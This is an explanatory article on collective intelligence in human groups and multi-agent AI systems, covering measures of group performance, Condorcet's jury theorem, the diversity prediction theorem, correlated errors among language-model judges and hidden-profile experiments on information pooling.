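# Collective Intelligence in Human Groups and Multi-Agent AI Systems

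## What collective intelligence is and how it is measured

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems and judge correctly, as distinct from the ability of its members. Juries, hospital teams, crowds of forecasters and sets of AI programs that divide up a research question all have it to some degree. A group can do better than any of its members would alone, but it can also do worse than its most capable member would. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists try to explain when each happens.

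An agent is anything that takes in information and acts towards a goal, whether a person, a program or an organisation. A group is several agents whose work or judgements go into one result, even if they never meet or know of one another. In computer science, a multi-agent system is several agents whose actions or messages affect one another, and their goals may be quite different. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a survey of networks that mix people and machines, lists competition, cooperation and joint decision-making among the things such systems do. One of its examples is a multiplayer game in which people face cheating bots.

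Agreement alone is not a sign of collective intelligence. If nine people copy a tenth person's answer, all ten agree, but the group knows no more than that one person did. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, a study of decision rules in groups, limits collective intelligence to what a group can do that no aggregation of individual efforts could. This definition sensibly excludes ten people who each stuff a hundred envelopes. It also excludes the average of many separate guesses, which can be more accurate than nearly all of the individual guesses and which many writers count as collective intelligence. When a group succeeds, it therefore helps to ask how much of the success came from combining people's answers and how much from letting them interact.

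The subject goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if independent voters are each more often right than wrong, their majority decision becomes more reliable as their number grows. In *Vox Populi*, Francis Galton (1907) reported that a crowd at a cattle show had judged the weight of an ox to within one per cent. By the middle of the twentieth century, social psychologists were comparing small groups with individuals in the laboratory. One of them, Ivan Steiner, complained in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966) that his colleagues often confused what groups accomplish with what they can accomplish. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups, like people, have a general intelligence that shows across different tasks. More recently, engineers have begun to combine AI agents into teams modelled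 partly on human groups.

### Four yardsticks

How well a group is judged to perform depends on what it is compared with. The usual comparisons are with its average member, its best member, the same number of people working separately, and its members' combined knowledge. Gayle Hill's 1982 review of experiments used nearly the same list, but with mathematical models of performance instead of combined knowledge.

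In a hypothetical example, Ana, Ben and Cat take a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. Alone, Ana would get nine right, missing only question 10. Ben and Cat would get six each: both know questions 1, 2, 3 and 10, Ben also knows 4 and 5, and Cat also knows 6 and 7. As a group, they discuss each question and go with the majority, but nobody changes their mind. Ben and Cat wrongly outvote Ana on questions 8 and 9 and correctly outvote her on question 10, so the group scores eight, one fewer than Ana would alone.

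| Yardstick | Score | The group's 8 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average member | 7 | better |
| Best member (Ana) | 9 | worse |
| The same three apart, with someone counting their votes | 8 | equal |
| Everything the three know together | 10 | worse |

The meeting did better than a randomly chosen member would have, but worse than Ana and no better than a simple count of votes. For every question, though, at least one member had the right answer.

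Beating the average member is the easiest of these tests, and researchers call it weak synergy. Beating the best member is strong synergy, which is usually what "synergy" alone means. The comparison with separate work isolates the effect of interaction, but it requires a rule for combining the separate answers, such as a vote, an average or a merged list. Pooled knowledge is the most demanding standard and the hardest to measure. On a yes-or-no quiz, a member may be right by luck, so counting the questions that somebody got right overstates what the group knows. The count can also understate the group's knowledge when an answer follows only from several facts that different people hold.

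Galton's ox-weighing data also show a crowd easily beating its typical member but not its best one. Some 800 people at a show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton discarded 13 cards as defective or illegible and took the median of the other 787 as the crowd's estimate. He reported a median of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original worksheets and corrected these figures to 1,208 lb and 1,197 lb, so the crowd missed by 11 lb. About half the individual guesses were more than 37 lb from the median, and Galton's table of percentiles implies that only about one in nine was as close to the true weight as the median was. One competitor guessed exactly 1,197 lb. The mean of all the guesses was also 1,197 lb, but a single contest is weak evidence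 for preferring means to medians.

Nobody could have identified that competitor beforehand, which is a persistent problem with comparing a group to its best member. Among 787 people, someone will come very close by chance, and the closest guess tends to improve as the group grows. An organisation might not need the group if it can reliably identify its best member in advance; otherwise, the comparison with the average member is more useful.

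In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people work on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. They compared these groups with "nominal groups" of the same size, made up of randomly drawn people who had done the task alone. The interacting groups outperformed a random member of the nominal group in 93% of conditions and its best member in 26%. Depending on the task, groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual.

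### Process loss and the type of task

Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, imagine people who pull 100 kg on average when alone, and groups of four who pull 105 kg. Such a group beats its average member, and yet something has plainly gone wrong in it. Steiner's model puts a name to the shortfall:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the group would achieve if it made the best possible use of its members' skill, knowledge and effort. In this example, that is 400 kg, so the process loss is 295 kg. J. Richard Hackman and Charles Morris later added a term for process gains, for groups that exceed their potential, for instance because members try harder when others are present.

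Losses can arise because members coordinate badly or because they hold back. Both causes could have contributed to the results of Max Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments. Ingham et al. (1974) report that his groups of eight pulled at only 49% of their members' average ability, though this figure deserves some caution because Ingham et al. could find no account of the study beyond a summary from 1927. Members may have pulled at different moments. They may also have slackened because nobody could tell who was pulling hard, a behavior psychologists call social loafing.

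What a group could achieve depends on how the task combines its members' contributions. Steiner distinguished several types of task on this basis, and most research has focused on three of them.

In an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what its members produce, as in pulling a weight or listing ideas. The group's potential output grows in proportion to the number of members.

A disjunctive task requires the group to settle on one member's proposal, as in solving a puzzle. The group's potential equals the performance of its best member. If each person independently has a 50% chance of solving the puzzle, the chance that at least one of *n* people solves it is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. With twenty people, success is so close to certain that adding another makes practically no difference.

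In a conjunctive task everyone must succeed, as when climbers on one rope cross an overhang. The group's potential equals the performance of its weakest member, and it falls as the group grows. If each climber has an independent 90% chance of getting across, three climbers have a 73% chance of all succeeding (0.9³), and ten have a 35% chance. A group can do better if the task is divisible, for example by sending the strongest climber ahead to fix ropes for the rest.

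The ox-guessing contest belongs to another type, which *Task performance*, a set of course notes from the University of Oregon, lists as compensatory. Averaging lets high and low errors offset each other, so the group should do better than most of its members.

The same people can therefore make a good group for one task and a poor one for another. Suppose one team has members with skill 9, 6 and 6, and another has three members with skill 7. Both have a potential of 21 on an additive task. The uneven team has higher potential on a disjunctive task (9 to 7), and the even team has higher potential on a conjunctive task (7 to 6).

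A group can fall short of its potential. On disjunctive tasks, a group in which someone has the right answer still has to recognise it. This is easy when the solution is obvious to everyone once somebody says it, which psychologists call a eureka effect, and much harder otherwise. In 1954 Paul Torrance gave a problem to three-man US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

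Brainstorming is an additive task on which groups show a loss. Experimenters compare a group that talks with a nominal group, whose members write their lists in separate rooms, counting duplicate ideas only once. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that the talking groups hardly ever produce as many ideas, and that their ideas are no better on average. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of the deficit to what they called production blocking, in which members have to wait because only one person can speak at a time.

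However, broad task types do not reliably predict whether groups will have an advantage. Hu and colleagues tested another well-known typology, by Joseph McGrath, and found almost as much variation in group advantage within its types as across all their tasks. Making words from letters and writing advertisements both count as generating ideas, yet groups beat the best individual only at making words. A model that used 24 features of each task, many of them from Steiner and other early theorists, predicted results on new tasks considerably better than McGrath's categories did.

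### Agents built on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to pursue a task over many steps, with tools and some form of memory. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write its next step. The text available to the model at each step is its context, and the maximum length of that text is the context window. Many agents also save notes in files so that they can resume a task after the window has filled.

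An instance is one running copy of a model. Two instances of the same model share weights, so they are liable to make the same mistakes. They have separate contexts, so neither has access to what the other has read since it started unless someone passes it on. A firm that wants a second person as good as its best analyst has to find one, but an operator with enough computing power can run a hundred more instances at will. Each new instance adds working capacity and room for more text, but it has the same training as the others.

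Engineers combine LLM agents in several ways. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a research system in which a lead agent, called the orchestrator, splits up a question and gives the parts to subagents that work in parallel. The company found at the time that such systems suited searches involving more information than fits in one context window. It found them poorly suited to work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which included most programming. Its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, now describes two arrangements. Subagents each have their own context window and report back to the conversation that started them, while members of an agent team share a task list and message each other directly. In a third arrangement, debate, several instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise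 their own, often over several rounds. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

Steiner's task types apply fairly easily to AI agents. If ten agents each write one part of a program that runs only when every part works, the task is conjunctive, and the same arithmetic applies as for the climbers. If ten agents each attempt the whole program and an automatic test picks out a version that works, the task is disjunctive, and the test provides the eureka effect. Agents that write at the same time avoid production blocking, but in the studies that Hemmatian and colleagues review, adding members brings diminishing returns in LLM groups, as it does in human groups, and large groups are harder to coordinate.

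The yardsticks need more adjustment. Among instances of one model with the same tools and the same information, no member is the best in any lasting sense. One may be right today where another is wrong, because chance plays a part in how a model chooses its words, but over many questions they will score alike. The comparison with separate work changes too, because the operator has an option that no manager of people has, which is to give one agent the computing budget of the whole team. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose to make this the standard test. Their "collaboration gain" is a ratio:

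Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Γ is the ratio of Φ_M, the performance of the multi-agent system, to Φ_S, the best that a single agent can do with the same total resources. Only a value above 1 counts as a gain from working together. Suppose one agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) solves 50 problems out of 100, and a team of five agents, each with the same budget, solves 60. If a single agent with 500,000 tokens also solves 60, then Γ is 1, and the team's improvement over the first agent came from the larger total budget.

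Whether resources count as "the same" is partly a matter of judgement. Fan and colleagues would count tokens for some tasks and tool calls or repeated attempts for others, and the choice can decide the result. Time is a separate consideration, since five agents working in parallel may finish long before one agent with five times the budget. Someone in a hurry could reasonably prefer the team even at a Γ of exactly 1.

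## Why many independent judgements can beat one

A group's gain from voting or averaging depends on how accurate its members are and how often they make the same mistakes, since only mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The same mathematics applies to people and AI agents, but copies of one model are much more likely to share a mistake than strangers in a crowd are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

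Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and each member casts one vote. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is above one half. He also assumed independence: given the true answer, whether one voter is right gives no clue to whether another is. Under these premises, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. (The usual statement covers only groups with an odd number of members, which cannot tie.)

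Suppose three independent voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same method gives the figures for larger groups.

| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
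| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The votes behave like tosses of a biased coin. In a large group, the share of correct votes is usually close to *p*. If 101 voters each have a 0.6 chance of being right, about 61 usually will be, and fewer than 51 rarely will. Even a slight edge is enough if the group is big, so at an accuracy of 0.51, a majority of 10,001 voters is right about 98% of the time.

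When each person is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate as the group grows. If 60% of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, polling more of them makes the majority more likely to choose Sydney, and asking one person at random would be better.

Unequal ability can also make a majority less accurate than its best member. If Ana, Ben and Cat from the quiz made their errors independently, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, their majority would be right only 79% of the time. Adding a weaker voter lowers the group's average accuracy but makes it easier to outvote one member's mistake, and either effect can be larger.

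Independent advisers can often disagree even when their majority is almost always right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet in about 61% of cases there are at least two votes on each side. When voters are independent and equally accurate, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin, because each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other. A result of 8 to 6 is therefore exactly as strong as a result of 2 to 0. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right after a vote of 8 to 6, compared with 93.8% for panels of 14 overall.

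### Averaging numerical guesses

For numerical estimates, such as the weight of Galton's ox, the counterpart to Condorcet's theorem is an identity, a piece of algebra that holds for any set of guesses, independent or not. The social scientist Scott Page made it widely known as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the guesses

The spread here is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, which statisticians call the variance. To derive the identity, write θ for the true value, *x* for any one guess and *m* for the mean of all the guesses. Each person's error has two parts:

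x − θ = (x − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − θ)² = (x − m)² + (m − θ)² + 2(x − m)(m − θ)

When we average this over everybody, the last term becomes zero because the differences between the guesses and their mean add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the spread plus (m − θ)², and subtracting the spread from both sides gives the identity.

Suppose three people guess 90, 110 and 130 when the true value is 100. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. Their mean guess is 110, and the average squared distance of the guesses from that mean is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3 = 266.7. Subtracting 266.7 from 366.7 leaves 100, which is the squared error of the mean guess, since it misses the true value by 10.

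Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average can never exceed the average squared error. By this measure, the crowd beats its average member whenever the guesses differ, but it does not always beat its best member. In the example, the people who guessed 90 and 110 came as close as the average did.

Any change to a guess alters the average squared error as well as the spread, so the minus sign does not imply that a group should seek as much diversity as possible.

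| Guesses (true value 100) | Mean | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 90, 110, 130 | 110 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
| 60, 110, 130 | 100 | 866.7 | 866.7 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 160 | 120 | 1,266.7 | 866.7 | 400 |

Lowering the 90 to 60 makes the mean exactly right, and raising the 130 to 160 doubles its miss, yet both changes increase the spread by the same amount. Random noise is no help either. If everyone adds a random number to their guess, the spread grows, but the average squared error grows slightly more. Diversity improves an average when it brings in errors that offset the ones already there, as people with different information or methods may do. (Page's theorem with Lu Hong about diverse teams is a separate result, which concerns searching for solutions.)

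### What shared errors cost

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but does not make the votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Jurors hear the same witnesses, speak the same language and sit in the same hot room, so if one of them is wrong, it is more likely that something misled them all.

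For averages, it is easy to work out what this costs. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity. Over many questions their errors average zero, each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances, each σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

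σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *k* independent estimates would have variance σ² / k. The two are equal when:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This *k* is the effective number of independent judgements. With 100 judgements and a correlation of 0.5, it is 100 / 50.5, or about 2.

| Correlation | 10 judgements are worth | 100 judgements are worth | Upper limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
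| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If people's errors have a correlation of r, their average is worth at most 1/r independent judgements, however many people join. Each error can be thought of as the sum of a part common to everyone and a personal part. Averaging removes the personal part but leaves the common part. Clemen and Winkler (1985) concluded more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

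With yes-or-no votes, the effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, and it does not directly give the accuracy of the majority. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a formula for that. In their model, each voter has a hidden score, partly common to all voters and partly personal, and votes correctly if the score clears a threshold. If the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is:

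Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are right 60% of the time, with ρ at 0.5, the formula gives an error rate of 36%, so an unlimited crowd would be right 64% of the time, slightly less often than three equally accurate independent voters.

Theorists have extended Condorcet's theorem to dependent voters in several ways. In an early model, each of the other voters copies an opinion leader with some probability, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates such influence to standard measures of correlation. In the 1990s, Krishna Ladha worked with pairwise correlations instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him and Sven Berg with theorems in which majorities do better as votes become more independent. Majority voting can still beat a single voter when votes are correlated, but adding voters may not help. Kaniovski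 (2008) proved that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make its decisions worse up to a certain size, beyond which enlarging it further improves them.

A later theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains why even a huge jury can fail. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials, and each juror is then right 70% of the time. In the other 10%, perhaps because a convincing witness is lying, each juror is right only 30% of the time. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right in the ordinary trials and almost certain to be wrong in the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy rises from 66% for a single juror towards a limit of 90%. The correlation between any two jurors in this example is only about 0.06, so even when average correlation is low, there can be a small set of cases in which most jurors are wrong.

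### How independent AI agents are

AI agents share causes of error even when they run on different models, because companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both missed it would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time. Some agreement above a third is to be expected, because question writers include tempting wrong answers, which would presumably attract many people too. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did pairs of accurate models, whichever company made them.

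Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link with ability using a stricter measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

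Other researchers have measured the correlation that goes into the effective-number formula, mostly on panels of LLM judges, which are models used to assess answers or label data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation with independent judges of the same ability, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

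Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, which would exaggerate the correlation. Ambiguity cannot fully explain it, because Kohli also found a correlation of 0.44 on a second task with fixed correct answers. People also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten of the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison is rough because the same annotators had also determined the correct answers.

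Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. They also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, and a mixed panel of six strong models and five small ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports similar figures for 21 configurations of models and prompts.

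| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 10 judges from 5 small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 3 strong models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 11 strong and small models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A panel with a higher effective number is not necessarily more accurate. On the 400 comparisons that all the judges completed, the majority vote of the three strong models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small-model judges and 91.5% for the mixed panel. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a second set of questions, about safety, where the strong models had a much smaller lead over the small ones. Greater independence is therefore worth seeking mainly when it requires little loss of accuracy.

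It is unclear why strong models share so many of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation on their main test barely changed when they adjusted for how hard the small models found each question, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that only the hardest questions are left. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, which would make every accurate judge miss the same questions. Randomly changing up to 10% of the keys made little difference to the correlation among the small-model judges. But wrong keys matter more for a panel that misses only 8% of questions, because a few of them could account for much of its apparent error.

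Copies of a single model are the least independent judges. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the hidden scores had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one. These models gave only an approve-or-reject verdict, and copies may diverge more when they reason at length. For open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6, which corresponds to roughly 0.4 between right-or-wrong outcomes, close to Kohli's figure. By Li and Hai's formula, a majority vote of infinitely many such models, each wrong 20% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

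### Sameness in open-ended work

Agents may make similar choices on the many tasks that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents, all running the same model, started building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. Although the agents could talk to one another, more than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can compile its own code.

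A duplicate name is harmless in itself, but if one agent makes a bad decision, others in the same position will probably make it too. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on the same model.

Researchers disagree about whether different models are also alike in open-ended work. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored the answers' similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Unrelated texts typically score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure, but answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers.

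Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to score higher for similarity than answers to unrelated ones. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect survives. However, the two clusters did not reappear in a fresh set of 750 metaphors about time, where 80.5% used a river and the rest were scattered over many other images. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

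Neither team collected answers from people, so their results cannot show that models are more alike than human writers. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett made that comparison on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more similar to each other than people's were.

### Varying models, prompts and information

An operator who wants more independent agents can change the prompt, the model or the information each agent receives. Changing the prompt achieves little on questions with a right answer. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The nine judges were still equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent judges. When Kohli had them reason step by step, the figure fell to 1.94. Prompting seems to matter more in open-ended work, where Schaeffer and colleagues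 report that it reliably increases the measured diversity of answers.

Using judges from different model families helps in some studies and hardly at all in others. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones, and the panel outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's panel, the correlations were much closer, at 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a family effect on one set of questions and none in the expected direction on another. Mixing levels of ability made a larger difference in their data. Strong and small models had an error correlation of only 0.07, compared with about 0.4 among the strong models. The company that made a model is a poor guide to its independence, and operators would do better to measure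 shared errors on questions with known answers.

Those measurements can also inform how the operator counts the votes. Weighting the votes can make better use of the independent evidence in a panel but cannot add to it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that weighting three judges' votes to account for their dependence beat simple majority voting. Kohli had less success, as the standard methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. Li and Hai kept the votes equal and set the number of approvals needed according to whether a false acceptance or a false rejection was worse. This reduced losses by about 16% compared with majority voting, but less than a fifth of the improvement came from modelling the correlations.

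Giving judges different information could make their errors less correlated. In the tests by Kohli, by Hossain and colleagues, and by Li and Hai, every judge saw the same material, so anything misleading in it could mislead them all. Agents that consult separate sources would not share that cause of error, although their training may still lead them to misread different sources in the same way. These studies do not measure how much the correlation would fall. Letting the agents confer before voting could undo some of the benefit, since in the human research that Hemmatian and colleagues review, people who see one another's answers converge and become less accurate as a group. But if the agents only vote, a fact that one agent finds affects only that agent's vote, even when it would have changed everyone's mind.

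## Why groups fail to use what only some members know

Discussion can spread what one member knows to the whole group, but groups spend much of their time on what everyone already knew. A fact that only one member knows often goes unmentioned or changes nobody's mind. Psychologists study this failure with a task called a hidden profile. The information all members share favours a wrong option, and they can identify the right one only by pooling what each knows privately.

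### How a hidden profile works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cat must choose between two job candidates, Reed and Shaw. There are 18 equally important facts about the candidates, divided up as in an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

| | All three know | Only Ana knows | Only Ben knows | Only Cat knows | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| For Reed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Against Reed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
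| For Shaw | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Against Shaw | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Ana knows two facts in Reed's favour and three against him, and three in Shaw's favour and two against, so she prefers Shaw. Ben and Cat do too. But the full set of facts has six in Reed's favour and three against, and three in Shaw's favour and six against. The group would vote unanimously for Shaw. No other way of combining the three preferences would help, because none of them indicates that Reed is stronger.

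Ben and Cat hold eight facts that Ana lacks, all of which help Reed's case. She would need to hear only three of them to change her mind. By her count Shaw is two facts ahead, so two would bring the candidates level and a third would put Reed in front.

### The evidence from human groups

The experiment that started this line of research was by Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. University students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to pick one. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of his rivals had four of each. ("Best" here means only that he had more of the qualities that other students had rated as desirable.)

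In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. In some of these groups, the partial profiles made the same rival look best to everyone. In the rest, they made each of the two rivals look best to half the group. The experimenters warned all participants that other members might have different information.

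| What members read | Members who preferred the best candidate beforehand | Members who preferred him afterwards | Groups that chose him |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Full profiles | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial profiles favouring one rival | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial profiles favouring different rivals | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Only seven of the groups with partial profiles (18%) chose the best candidate, and all seven happened to begin with at least two members who preferred that candidate. Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences members already held. Where the partial profiles favoured one rival, his support among individuals rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, although most of them had read those points at the start. Stasser and Titus found no sign that initial disagreement made groups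 search more thoroughly, although they had expected it to.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). Larger groups talked for longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on facts that everybody knew.

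### Why private facts get lost

Chance alone gives shared facts an advantage. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of remembering and mentioning it, independently of the others. If *n* members know the fact, the probability that none of them mentions it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that it comes up is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, a fact known to three 66%, and a fact known to six 88%. Shared facts therefore come up more often even when no member is biased toward them, and their advantage grows with the size of the group.

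In the hiring example, a *p* of 0.3 means Ana hears an average of 2.4 of the eight facts she lacks. She needs to hear at least three to change her mind, which happens only 45% of the time. If *p* were 0.5, she would hear enough 86% of the time. A more thorough discussion could therefore solve this problem if people mentioned facts at random.

They probably do not. Stasser and Titus argue that people more easily recall facts that support their own preference, and that they feel expected to argue for it. All four of Ana's private facts count against Shaw or in favour of Reed, so if she argues for Shaw, she will leave out the facts the others need to hear.

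Repeating what everyone knows also earns social approval. Group members tend to think better of one another's abilities when they mention shared information, perhaps because listeners can tell that it is right. Leaders, acknowledged experts and other high-status members need this approval less, and they mention more of their private information. Junior members risk more by raising something nobody else has heard of.

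A private fact can fail to persuade the group even after someone mentions it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments which found that people discount information that contradicts their first preference and give more weight to information that another member confirms. In a hidden profile, a private fact is at a disadvantage on both counts because it contradicts what most members think and nobody else can confirm it. Shared facts also come up repeatedly, and people are poor at correcting for repetition when they weigh arguments.

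It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributes, but getting private facts into the discussion clearly matters. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts than private ones, but only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

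### Knowing who knows what

A group that cannot discuss everything can do better if its members know whom to ask. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner coined the term "transactive memory" for a system in which people remember different things and also remember who knows what. In a couple, one partner may keep track of the bills and the other of family birthdays. Neither has to learn the other's part as long as each knows that the other is keeping track of it.

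In a 1995 study, Liang, Moreland and Argote taught students to assemble a radio. Some students trained in the groups they would later be tested in, and others trained alone before joining a group. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. Their members had specialised in different parts of the job and trusted one another's knowledge of it, which statistically accounted for their advantage.

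In a hidden-profile experiment reported in *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. When each member had some clues the others lacked, groups in which at least two people knew each other did better. The strangers tended to combine their separate opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information.

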